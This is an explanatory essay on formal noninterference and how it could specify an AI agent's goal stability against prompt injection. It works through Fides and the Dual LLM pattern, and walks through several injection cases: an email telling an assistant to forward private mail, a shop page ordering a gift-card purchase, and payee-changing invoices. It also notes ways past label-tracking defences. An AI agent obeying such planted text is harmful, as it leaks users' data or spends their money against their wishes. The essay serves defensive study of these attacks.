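# Noninterference as a Specification of Goal Stability under Adversarial Inputs

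## What noninterference requires

A computer system has the property of noninterference when changing a designated class of inputs never changes a designated class of outputs. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, then at the research institute SRI International, introduced the idea in 1982 for shared computers on which some users' work must stay hidden from others. SRI describes it as a relation between two domains of a system in which no action in one can influence later observations in the other. Its best-known use is in military multilevel security, where people with different clearances work on the same machine.

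Researchers now apply noninterference to AI agents, which read text written by strangers while carrying out a user's request. A proof that this text can never change an agent's objective would show that the objective is stable under attack in an exact sense. Most existing theorems give a similar guarantee for the agent's actions or the user's data. How much they establish about the agent's objective depends on details of the definition of noninterference.

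### The 1982 definition

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) treat a system as a state machine with users, states, commands and outputs. One function takes the current state, a user and a command, and returns the next state. Another takes a state and a user, and returns what that user sees, such as a screen display or a listing. The machine starts in a fixed initial state. A history is a list of pairs, each a user and the command that user issued.

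Take two groups of users, G and H. For any history w, strike out every command that a member of G issued, and write del(w) for what remains. Then G does not interfere with H if, for every history w and every user u in H,

view(w, u) = view(del(w), u)

where view(w, u) is the output u sees after the machine has worked through w. Members of H see exactly what they would have seen if nobody in G had touched the machine. The equation has to hold for every history, including those in which the members of G conspire, so no ingenuity on their part gets a message across.

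The deletion can also target particular commands instead of particular users. In one of the paper's examples, the deleted commands are those that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these commands do not interfere with a user u, no one can use them to change what u reads from F. If F does not exist at the start, u will keep being told that there is no such file, even after someone creates it.

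Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of noninterference assertions. They express multilevel security as one assertion for each pair of levels, which is that users at or above the higher level do not interfere with users at or below the lower level. They contrast this with earlier techniques, which traced every path along which information might flow and left the analyst with many cases that could never occur.

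A noninterference proof is limited by the model of the machine. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function contains all the information the system gives its users, and they exclude whatever people learn by other routes. If a real machine also reveals information through its response time, and the model doesn't include time, the proof does not cover that leak. Goguen and Meseguer also describe four stages of work: identify a community's needs, express them as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. They consider only the last stage purely mathematical. For an AI's objectives, the difficulty begins with the formal requirement, because someone has to specify which part of the machine counts as the goal.

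### Two runs side by side

Later work mostly states the property as a comparison of two runs. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field, give the version for programs. Write s ~ s′ when two starting states agree on their public values, and r ≈ r′ when an observer of public values cannot tell two results apart. A program P is secure if, for all starting states,

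s ~ s′ implies P(s) ≈ P(s′).

More generally, inputs that agree on the part allowed to matter must yield outputs that agree on the protected part.

For the 1982 machine the two forms are equivalent. If two histories differ only in G's commands, deleting those commands leaves the same shortened history, so if deletion never changes what H sees, H sees the same thing in both. Conversely, a shortened history differs from the original only in G's commands, so if such differences never change what H sees, neither does deletion. In practice, the deletion form doesn't cover a secret that was in memory from the start, because it removes only G's commands and the initial state is fixed. Comparing two runs also covers such a secret if the starting state varies between them.

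A small program illustrates the test. It has two inputs, p and q, and q must not matter. Its three outputs all start at zero.

```
x := p
y := q
if q > 100 then z := 1
```

Let q be someone's salary in thousands, and let the outputs appear on a public web page. Suppose the program runs twice with the same p.

| | p | q | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 7 | 50 | 7 | 50 | 0 |
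| Run 2 | 7 | 150 | 7 | 150 | 1 |

The output x passes. The output y fails because the second line copies the salary onto the page. The output z also fails, although no line copies q into it, because z is 1 exactly when the salary exceeds 100. A reader who sees z = 0 therefore learns that the salary does not exceed 100, even though the assignment never ran. Denning made this observation in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) and introduced the terms explicit flow for copying and implicit flow for a flow through a branch condition. An implicit flow occurs whether or not the program takes the branch.

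Deleting the second line therefore does not make the program secure. The program would be secure if the test in the third line were also changed to p > 100.

A monitor that marks values only when the program copies them misses implicit flows. In Run 1, for example, the program copies nothing into z, so z goes unmarked. The usual remedy is to track what the program's position depends on. While the program is executing a conditional that tests q, every variable the conditional could assign counts as dependent on q. Sabelfeld and Myers describe compilers that check these dependencies before the program runs, when they can examine both branches.

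### From secrecy to integrity

The discussion so far has been about confidentiality, which keeps secret inputs from affecting public outputs. Integrity is the parallel requirement that untrusted inputs not affect trusted outputs. Kenneth Biba set out this parallel in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force that predates Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference.

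Under the secrecy rules of Biba's time, a process could read only files at or below its own secrecy level and write only to files at or above it. Biba's strict integrity policy reverses both rules and replaces secrecy with trustworthiness, so a process may read only files at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to files no more trustworthy than itself. Data can therefore never travel from a less trusted file to a more trusted one, however many intermediaries handle it.

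Noninterference can be reversed in the same way, by replacing the label "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". The definition and the three-line program stay the same. In the example, q becomes a number on a stranger's web page, y becomes the amount of a payment, and z = 1 approves the payment. The table of the same two runs then shows that the stranger sets the amount and, through the branch, decides whether the money leaves the account.

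One of Goguen and Meseguer's example policies names a single security officer and asserts that anyone else's use of the commands that alter the permissions table interferes with nobody, so only the officer's changes to the table have any effect. A table that governs what a system may do, and that only the officer can alter, is about as close as the 1982 paper comes to a protected goal.

In Biba's account, a person has integrity if they behave consistently by some standard, whether or not that standard is good. A computer system likewise has integrity if it behaves as its creator intended. Proof that strangers cannot change an agent's goal would therefore not show that the goal was good. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that the parallel between integrity and secrecy is limited, because a program can damage integrity without any outside influence, just by computing the wrong answer.

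The strict policy also puts much material out of a trusted process's reach. Biba considered two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a process may read anything, but its trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and from then on it can write only at that level or below. The MITRE report calls the results "rather disagreeable", because a process can lock itself out of files it needs and recover only by starting again. Under the ring policy, a process may read anything and keep its level, but its own code must check what it reads. Anyone who builds an agent that reads strangers' emails faces much the same choice.

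Real systems need more than two classes, and Denning showed how to order them. Every piece of data carries a label, and a relation between labels determines where the data may flow. For example, medical records may flow into a file labelled "medical and financial" but not into one labelled "financial". When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the lowest label into which both may flow. Denning argued from consistency (if a may flow to b and b to c, then a may flow to c) that the labels form a lattice, a partial order in which any two labels have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For trust, combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result, so one sentence from a stranger makes a whole mixed document untrusted. A single label can record both secrecy and trust. Information-flow control enforces these rules by carrying labels through a computation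 and blocking the operations they forbid. A persistent problem is label creep, in which labels only become more restrictive as data mixes, until the results carry labels too restrictive for their intended use.

### Why one log is not enough

An auditor can check some security rules from the log of a single run, but not noninterference. For the rule "never write to the network after reading a file", the auditor looks for a network write that follows a file read. For noninterference, suppose the log of the small program shows y = 150. The program may have copied a secret, or it may print 150 every time. The log is the same in both cases, so the auditor also needs to know what the program would have output for a different q.

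In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider named this kind of requirement. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, in effect the set of systems that a policy allows. Some hyperproperties don't concern secrecy, such as "the mean response time over all runs is under one second." This is a hyperproperty because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs were.

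Two runs of a deterministic system are enough to refute noninterference if they agree on everything except q and differ in a protected output. When the possible inputs are unlimited, no set of tests can confirm noninterference, so confirming it requires an argument about the system itself that covers every pair of runs.

Filling in a system's details can also make it violate a hyperproperty it previously satisfied. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left unspecified. Its set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A more specific version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original permitted, but it violates the policy. A guarantee for a loosely specified agent may fail in the same way once engineers substitute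 a particular model.

### Agents and prompt injection

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a user's request and writes a call to a tool, such as a mail client or a web browser. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the result and chooses its next step.

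*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, traces the weakness to how agents receive input. Conventional programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input, while an agent holds them all in a single context, divided only by textual markers that the model may not respect. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test suite, represents the context as a plain concatenation of trusted instructions and untrusted observations. The model computes each next token from the whole context, so a designer who wants noninterference has to build the separation. Because models usually choose their words with some randomness, an exact definition of noninterference also has to compare the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs.

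Prompt injection is the attack that exploits this arrangement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines it as the agent obeying data that it was only meant to read. Suppose a user asks an agent which invoices in an inbox are due this week. One email contains a genuine invoice and, beneath it, an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the user's ten latest messages to an outside address. The agent has to open the email to answer the question, and when it does, it forwards the messages.

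Two runs can have the same user request and inboxes that differ only in the added line. The agent lists invoices in both runs, but with the added line it also sends out private mail. Even if the attacker's words don't appear in the output, they determine which tool the agent calls, much as q determined the value of z.

The terms for such attacks refer to goals more often than the definitions do. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) links malicious attacks of this kind to "goal hijacking", a term from a list of risks to agents by OWASP, a software-security organisation. But the paper defines its own term, intent drift, as behaviour that departs from a profile of what the agent's trusted sources intended. Like that paper, *AgentSecBench* tests behaviour and does not look for a goal inside the agent. An adversary picks the untrusted text, the model produces an output, and an evaluator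 checks a protected condition on that output.

A more immediate problem with strict noninterference is that an agent could not do the inbox task if no part of its output could depend on untrusted emails. The user asked about due dates, which are in emails from other people. If the sender had put next month's date on the invoice, the agent's answer should have been different. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, rejects plain noninterference for agents for this reason, and also because a useful agent may disclose its user's data by design. Older security work handles such cases with deliberate exceptions. Declassification releases a secret, and endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted.

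One can also keep the comparison between two runs but restrict what varies. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, represents the input as a pair (t, u), where t contains the legitimate request and system instructions and u contains the untrusted content. Its attacks insert instructions at a chosen place in u and preserve all the original content. The invoice dates are then the same in both runs, so a difference in behaviour comes from the insertion. This isolates the effect of injected instructions quite well, but it doesn't cover a sender who lies about the date.

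Alternatively, the specification can protect only the agent's objective and let the answer vary with the emails. The changed date then causes no violation, and the attacker's line causes one only if it altered the objective. This is hard to determine, because the user's question stayed in the agent's context word for word throughout, yet the agent still forwarded the messages.

In an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues ask, as a topic for further research, whether formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended, could extend to AI. They name properties that one might want to verify: that a system's internal processes attain the goals specified for it, that its goals "remain constant in the face of adversaries attempts to change them", and that there is some bound on how far adversarial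 inputs can deceive it. Many participants at the 2017 Oxford workshop that preceded the report doubted that anyone could verify such complex systems, although proofs already existed for a compiler and for the core of an operating system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still includes formal verification in its research agenda and adds that AI-generated code could make it practical at scale.

The 2018 appendix lists constant goals separately from resistance to deception, and the inbox example shows why. A forged due date misleads an agent that is still trying to answer its user's question, while the order to forward private mail makes the agent work for someone else. Noninterference could express the requirement that goals stay constant, but only after someone has specified which part of the agent is its goal, and the appendix does not define a goal.

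## A shopping assistant: three ways to say its goal is unaffected

A user asks an agent to buy the cheapest kettle under $40, and the agent reads a shop's web page to find the prices. The request is trusted input and the page is untrusted. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, uses the term goal integrity to mean that an agent pursues "its authorized objective and associated constraints without adversarial redirection". To state this as a noninterference requirement, we have to choose which output the page must not change. Three candidates are the agent's actions, its record of the request, and the rule that maps its beliefs to actions.

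This agent is invented, and its parts are more cleanly separated than any real agent's. It copies the request into a record, reads the prices, and makes one purchase. It always does the same thing on the same inputs. Suppose we run it on four versions of the page.

| Page | Price shown for A | Price shown for B | Other text | The agent buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $30 | $35 | none | A |
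| 2 | $38 | $35 | none | B |
| 3 | $30 | $35 | an instruction to buy a gift card | a gift card |
| 4 | $30 | $25 (false) | none | B |

Kettle B really costs $35 throughout. On page 4 the user therefore pays $5 more than A would have cost.

Here r is the request and w is the page. Each condition below must hold for every request r and every pair of pages w and w′, so one counterexample is enough for the agent to fail it.

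### Protecting the actions

The first condition is noninterference applied directly to the action sequence:

Act(r, w) = Act(r, w′)

Here Act(r, w) is the list of tool calls the agent makes for request r on page w. The agent fails this condition because its tool calls differ between pages 1 and 2. It buys A on one and B on the other, as the user wanted.

As with the invoice dates in the inbox example, the right output depends on untrusted data, so a cleverer agent could do no better. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the agent's tools return, and data dependent otherwise. Buying the cheapest kettle is data dependent, as is much other shopping. For example, *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web shopping agents,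 includes tasks in which the agent reads reviews and ratings before deciding whether to buy.

Real agents respond to prices. In the experiments in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a 10% increase in a product's price cut a model's odds of choosing it by about 20% under the default instructions. Under the action condition, every such response is interference.

Even so, published guarantees mostly protect actions. Costa and colleagues describe a policy under which an agent may make a consequential tool call only if the call and its arguments derive from trusted data. The kettle agent reads the page before it buys, so this policy would block all four purchases. The action condition would hold, but the user would not get a kettle. The theorem in *The LLMbda Calculus* is also about a program's outputs, and guarantees that untrusted data cannot affect trusted observations.

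A page might also keep the agent in a loop so that it never buys anything. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) gives a strict form of noninterference under which this counts as interference, because every observation in one run must also appear in the other.

### Protecting the stored goal

The second condition protects the record:

Goal(r, w) = Goal(r, w′)

Goal(r, w) is what the record contains when the run ends. The condition is easy to guarantee because the agent writes the record before it opens the page, and ordinary software makes the record read-only. The kettle agent satisfies the condition on all four pages, including page 3, where the record still reads "cheapest kettle under $40" while the agent pays for a gift card.

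The condition assumes that the record controls what the agent does. In a language-model agent, the record is usually more text in the context, and the model may not act on it. A useful guarantee therefore needs a second part that ties the agent's actions to the record.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) supplies both parts. One function extracts the objective from the user's prompt alone, so no web page can affect it and the stored-goal condition holds by construction. The other takes an action, the history so far and the objective, and returns 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it doesn't. Buying the gift card gets a 0. Buying B on page 4 would presumably get a 1, because the history contains only the false price. Siu and colleagues call these functions oracles. They specify what a defence would have to determine, and perfect implementations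 may not exist. In practice, the second function might be another language model.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* has a similar structure. It checks each action against a profile of the agent's purpose, and an injected instruction that the agent reads and ignores does not count as drift. The check was tested on more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions. It scored 0.949 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of good runs from bad and 0.5 is guessing. The same check scored 0.897 when it used the agent's raw configuration instead of the profile. The check is a useful detector, but it will miss some attacks.

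Checking actions against a record also differs from noninterference because it applies to one run at a time. A faulty agent that buys a gift card whatever the page contains satisfies every noninterference condition in this section, because no page changes its actions, its record or its decision rule. Checking its actions against the record would reveal the fault at the first purchase.

*Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture* (Xiang, 2026) proposes a design that cryptographically binds every intent the system may execute to the user's original request and rejects intents whose meaning diverges too far from it. Xiang describes a formal framework proving that goal integrity holds even if an attacker controls the model. The cryptography can establish which request an action is attached to, but to judge whether a gift card is a reasonable response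 to a request for a kettle, the design relies on a threshold for similarity in meaning, which someone has to set.

### Protecting the decision rule

The third condition looks at how the agent gets from what it believes to what it does. Let Bel(w) be the prices the agent believes after reading page w, and let Rule(r, w) be the function that it then uses to turn prices into a purchase, so that

Act(r, w) = Rule(r, w)(Bel(w)).

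The condition is that the page may change the beliefs but not the function:

Rule(r, w) = Rule(r, w′)

On pages 1, 2 and 4, the agent uses the same function, which is to buy the kettle it believes is cheapest if it believes the price is under $40. On page 3, it buys the gift card regardless of the prices. Pages 1 and 3 give it identical beliefs, but it makes different purchases, so the function must have changed.

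| Compared with page 1 | Actions | Stored goal | Decision rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page 2: honest price change | changed | unchanged | unchanged |
| Page 3: obeyed instruction | changed | unchanged | changed |
| Page 4: false price | changed | unchanged | unchanged |

Only the third condition separates page 2 from page 3, which is a strong reason to prefer it as a specification of goal stability. It also permits page 4, where the false price misleads the agent without changing its goal, as a forged due date would in the inbox example. A user who wants protection from page 4 needs a further requirement about evidence. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate property from resistance to injected instructions.

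An outside tester cannot observe the function, but can test a consequence of the condition:

if Bel(w) = Bel(w′), then Act(r, w) = Act(r, w′)

If this holds for all pages, one fixed function f describes everything the agent does in response to r. For each price table b, f(b) is the agent's purchase on any page that produces b. The test guarantees that all such pages lead to the same purchase. The agent's internal function might still vary in ways that don't affect the purchase being tested, which matters if the agent has a memory. For example, a page could contain an instruction to buy gift cards next week without changing today's purchase. To detect this, the tester would have to count next week's purchases as part of Act.

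The nearest published definition is in *AgentSecBench*. It uses a leakage function, which returns the part of an untrusted text that the agent is allowed to use, and a predicate that identifies bad outputs. For any two texts with the same allowed part, one of them free of unauthorised commands, the probability of a bad output must differ by at most a small number ε. For the kettle agent, let the allowed part be the prices and let a bad output be any purchase other than a kettle. Pages 1 and 3 have the same prices, but the probability of a bad output rises from 0 on page 1 to 1 on page 3, so the agent fails. Page 4 is compared with a harmless page that honestly offers B for $25. The agent buys B on both, so there is no violation.

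This definition still protects a chosen fact about the output, not the rule itself. Suppose a fifth page has the prices of page 1 plus an instruction to buy B, and the agent obeys. A stranger's instruction has overridden the user's, but the predicate just described doesn't fire because the agent has still bought a kettle. A predicate for "bought a kettle other than the cheapest one shown" would fire. The experiments in *AgentSecBench* use much narrower predicates, which check the output for exact marker strings.

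The fifth page also divides the decision-rule condition from the closest published parallel to these examples. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, considers an agent that a user has told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The agent obeys whatever the invoice contains, and there are four invoices:

- an ordinary one;
- one with an instruction to change the payee to Mallory;
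- one with an instruction to pay Mallory £1000 as well;
- one with an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards.

Dongol's criterion, relative integrity, compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and never obeys untrusted text. If untrusted content can change the real agent's actions, the reference agent must be able to take the same actions given the same trusted inputs, though possibly after reading a different invoice. The third and fourth invoices fail because the reference agent never pays twice and never deletes anything. The second passes because the attacker could have achieved the same effect with an invoice that simply named Mallory as payee.

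By the same reasoning the fifth kettle page passes, because an agent that obeys none of the page's instructions also buys B when B is cheaper. This result is sensible as a judgment of harm, since the seller could have got the same sale with a false price. But it is wrong about the agent's objective, because the agent was working for the seller during that purchase. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which a malicious reviewer hides instructions in a product review to stop a shopping agent from buying that product. The attack succeeds if the agent visits the product's page and then selects something else, though a bad review with no hidden instructions could lead to the same purchase.

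Siu and colleagues describe a related case and handle it less consistently. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on a recipe site directs it to pay with a particular card. They call this a violation even though the payment serves the user's objective, because only the user should choose the card. But their combined formula permits the payment. It first requires every action to serve the objective. It also requires that either the action serves the objective or every instruction behind it comes from an authenticated source, which adds nothing because any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second.

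### Where beliefs end and goals begin

The decision-rule condition depends on the choice of Bel. If Bel(w) is the entire page, including any instructions, then two pages produce equal beliefs only when they are identical. No agent can fail the test, and obeying the gift-card text counts as the agent's fixed way of responding to it. If Bel(w) is empty, all pages produce equal beliefs, and the test becomes the action condition. The natural choice for the kettle example lies between these, because prices are clearly evidence in that task. It is uncertain whether a trained model separates evidence from other text in this way.

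Model developers already ask for something like this. Chat models mark each stretch of text with a role such as user or tool, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that tool text should be "incorporated, but never obeyed". Under that rule, a web page could change the model's beliefs and nothing else. Their experiments suggest that models break the rule because they judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. They trained classifiers to read from a model's internal state which role it assigns to a piece of text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about roles and 70% where they found the most.

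On this account, the agent may have come to believe on page 3 that the user asked for a gift card. Its rule, "buy what the user asks for", never changed, so page 3 would be a case of false belief, like page 4. Ye and colleagues also point out that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model mistook the source of an instruction or identified it correctly and obeyed anyway.

One repair is to let the page change what the agent believes about kettles but not what it believes about the user's wishes. Page 3 then violates the condition under either explanation, and page 2 still satisfies it. In effect, this applies the stored-goal condition to the agent's understanding of the request, which is harder to locate than a file.

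Some influences fit neither category well. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that a product's position in the list significantly affected which one models chose. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which product order and short textual nudges also shifted agents' choices in large and predictable ways. If a shop swaps two kettles on the page and the agent changes its purchase, the agent fails the test because its action changed while the prices stayed the same, though few people would say its goal had changed. A designer could add position to the list of permitted beliefs, but then a seller who pays for the top slot may steer the purchase.

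Siu and colleagues give a harder case, in which a cooking assistant reads a recipe that recommends a brand of pan and adds a new skillet to the order. They classify this as task drift and note that nobody commanded the purchase. But the assistant could equally be following a fixed rule, "buy what dinner requires", after changing its belief about what dinner requires. Which description fits depends on how broadly one reads the user's request.

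### A stable goal is not a fixed goal

In all three conditions the request r is the same on both sides. They say nothing about what happens when r changes, and a user who writes "make it a toaster" should get a toaster. A fixed goal would satisfy a much stronger equation,

Goal(r, w) = Goal(r′, w′)

for all requests as well as all pages, and an agent that satisfied it could not take a new order or a cancellation. Goal stability restricts who may change the goal. It has the same form as Goguen and Meseguer's policy that only the security officer's commands affect the permissions table, which the officer remains free to rewrite.

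Trusted instructions can greatly change a decision rule. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that a 10% price increase cut a product's odds of being chosen by about 20%, but by roughly 46% to 60% when models were told to prioritise price and ignore position. A user who wrote those instructions would be directing the agent. If the agent obeyed the same words on a seller's page, it would violate the decision-rule condition.

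Someone therefore has to decide who counts as trusted, and published schemes differ. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different levels of authority. Anthropic names itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users as Claude's "principals". *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* ranks an organisation's policies above the agent's assigned role, and the role above the developer's configuration. It leaves the user out of the trusted specification because a user may also be mistaken or malicious. Under that scheme, a user could not turn a shopping assistant into a general-purpose chatbot.

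The order of events matters because trusted parties may change the goal partway through. Dongol gives the example of a user who sends "cancel" while an agent is handling a payment. An attacker who delays the payment until after the cancellation changes neither the user's messages nor the list of payments. Relative integrity therefore compares a single list of trusted inputs and effects in the order they happened. A noninterference condition for the kettle agent would need such a list if the user could cancel the purchase.

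## Fides: tracking trust labels through an agent

Fides, an agent design from Microsoft, labels every piece of data an agent handles and checks the labels before the agent acts. It requires consequential tool calls to derive from trusted data, the same rule that stopped all four kettle purchases. Costa and colleagues make the rule workable by having the agent pass untrusted text from tool to tool without reading it.

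### The agent loop

The Fides paper models an agent as four parts. The datastore holds everything outside the conversation, such as mailboxes, files and bank accounts. Tools are functions that read and change the datastore. The language model takes a list of messages and returns either a tool call or a final response. The planner is ordinary code that connects the other parts. It receives the latest message, updates its record of the conversation, and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish with an answer to the user.

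The simplest planner, which Costa and colleagues call basic, makes whatever tool calls the model requests and adds every result to the conversation, as the inbox agent did.

Fides treats the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model as trusted. The attacker controls some of the data that tools return. The threat model therefore excludes tools with malicious descriptions and users who paste hostile text into their requests.

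### One email task, with labels

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise their three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. With the basic planner and label checks, the task goes like this:

1. The user's request enters the conversation with the label "trusted".
2. The model requests the emails. The conversation contains only trusted text, so the request is trusted too, and the mail tool runs.
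3. The mail tool returns the emails. Strangers can write to the user, so the tool labels the text untrusted.
4. The planner adds the emails to the conversation, which, like any mixed document, becomes untrusted as a whole.
5. The model writes a summary and requests a call to the Slack tool. Fides has no precise way to tell which words in the conversation led to this request, so the request gets the label of the whole conversation.
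6. Before the Slack tool runs, a policy check finds an untrusted request for a consequential action and blocks it.

An injected order to send the emails elsewhere would fail at step 6, but the user's own task fails there too. Every later consequential request in the conversation also fails, because nothing makes the conversation trusted again. This is Biba's low-water mark policy applied to a conversation, and the agent loses access to its tools just as processes under Biba's policy lost access to their files.

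In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, turning on the checks cut the basic planner's success rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. The rate for travel tasks barely fell, because many of their tools are allowed to run on untrusted data as long as no confidential information leaks.

This spread of restrictive labels is a form of label creep, also called overtainting. Some systems try to limit it by estimating which messages influenced the model's response and regenerating the response from those messages alone. *APPA* (2026) keeps the conservative labels and searches for a permitted way to continue after a call is blocked. The problem persists in *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell that tracks labels for agents. Blocking every violation there without offering human approval cut completion of one set of tasks from 88.2% to 58.8%.

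### Hiding the text

The remedy in Fides comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), a blog post that proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, so Willison can assume that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software between the two models stores untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

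In Fides, the email task becomes three calls:

```
#emails  = read_emails(number=3)
#summary = query_llm("Summarise these", input=#emails)
send_message(to=colleague, message=#summary)
```

The planner's conversation now contains the names `#emails` and `#summary` but not the text they stand for, so the conversation and the request to send the message both stay trusted. The software fills in the summary only when the Slack tool runs.

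Fides hides less data than Willison's design. It creates a variable only when a piece of data would lower the conversation's label, so a trusted date can stay visible beside an untrusted email body. The planner can also read a variable's contents, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted. CaMeL, a related system from Google DeepMind, does not let the plan depend on tool results in this way.

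A query to the quarantined model can specify a fixed output format. If the planner asks for a date, the software can restrict the model's choice of tokens so that it can output only a date. The answer keeps its untrusted label, although a policy may exempt answers with very few possible values, such as yes or no.

An attacker can still affect what the quarantined model writes. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with instructions to produce an empty summary. The agent then sends a useless message to the right person, and the call passes the policy check. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but no summary of a stranger's email would pass it. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and because one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

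### Tasks with one plan for every inbox

The three calls work whatever the emails contain, so this task, unlike the kettle purchase, is data independent. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve a task when the datastore starts in state d, the requirement that one sequence must work in every case becomes

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

where the intersection runs over all the starting states the task allows. Read literally, this would exclude even forwarding an email, because the forwarded text differs between inboxes. The examples in the paper fit the definition only if two calls count as the same when they name the same variable, whatever it holds.

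Suppose the user asks the agent to check the three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. This task is data dependent because the contents of the emails determine whether a calendar call is needed.

Noninterference suits data-independent tasks because a plan that doesn't depend on the untrusted data can still be correct. Fides comes close to guaranteeing such a plan. If two inboxes differ only in untrusted text, and the planner hides all of that text in variables, the two conversations begin identically. At each step, a deterministic model requests the same call in both, and the result enters both under the same variable name, so they remain identical. If the planner opens a variable, the conversations may diverge, but both are then untrusted, and a strict check blocks every consequential call. Either way, the two runs make the same consequential calls,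 except that the contents of the variables may differ.

Costa and colleagues do not state this as a theorem, and it holds only if the model is deterministic, the policy makes no exceptions, and everything left visible is independent of the attacker. The last condition is easy to miss. In one run in the paper, a user asked the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner could not read the messages, but it could see how many variables each channel returned, and it chose a channel that returned none. Anyone able to post in that channel could have changed the outcome.

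### Explicit secrecy

The paper's formal claim is about confidentiality. Costa and colleagues reject noninterference as too restrictive for this purpose, because it would essentially forbid any call with public effects after a call that may have read a secret. They aim for explicit secrecy, a property that *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) introduced to describe what label tracking achieves in ordinary programs.

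To test a run for explicit secrecy, write down the steps that changed data and leave out the decisions that selected those steps. What remains is a fixed procedure g that turns a starting datastore into a final one. The run passes if, for every datastore d′ that agrees with the run's starting datastore d on public values,

g(d) ≈ g(d′)

where ≈ means that the results also agree on public values. In the three-line salary program, the step `y := q` fails because it copies the salary. The conditional assignment passes, because the extracted step is just `z := 1`, although the value of z reveals whether the salary exceeds 100.

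Explicit secrecy therefore misses implicit flows. An agent might read a medical file and then open one of two public web pages depending on the diagnosis. Neither page request contains the diagnosis, but someone who sees which page the agent opened can infer it. The model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets.

Neither noninterference nor explicit secrecy implies the other, although Costa and colleagues describe noninterference as stronger. Schoepe and colleagues give the program "if h = 0 then output h, else output 0", where h is secret. It always outputs 0, so it satisfies noninterference. It fails explicit secrecy because the step "output h", considered without the test before it, would reveal h.

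In the Fides paper, Costa and colleagues prove only a lemma that g correctly reproduces the run it came from, assuming a deterministic model and two levels of secrecy. They assert that the label-tracking loop enforces explicit secrecy but print no proof. Schoepe and colleagues did prove such results for simplified versions of several tools that track labels in conventional software. They also note that the property carries over to integrity by the usual substitution of "untrusted" for "secret".

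The definition has another gap when applied to agents, because it treats the conversation as part of the decisions it ignores. Suppose a tool returns a secret and the model copies it into a public post. The extracted procedure contains the post's text as a fixed argument, so it has the same public effect on every datastore, and the run satisfies the definition. Fides would block that post under a suitable confidentiality policy, so it enforces more than the property requires.

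A prompt injection works mainly by changing which tools the agent calls, and explicit secrecy does not cover that choice, even in its integrity form. Fides stops such attacks by labeling every model output according to everything the model has read, then checking the label of the tool call.

Ignoring implicit flows may be a reasonable compromise in ordinary software. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, found that tracking explicit flows was enough for most of the security problems they examined. The compromise is less safe for language models, because text a model reads can affect any later decision.

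### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. Each user task runs against every attack goal in its setting. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text naturally would, such as in an email body, and fixed checks on the final state of the simulated accounts determine whether the attack succeeded (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

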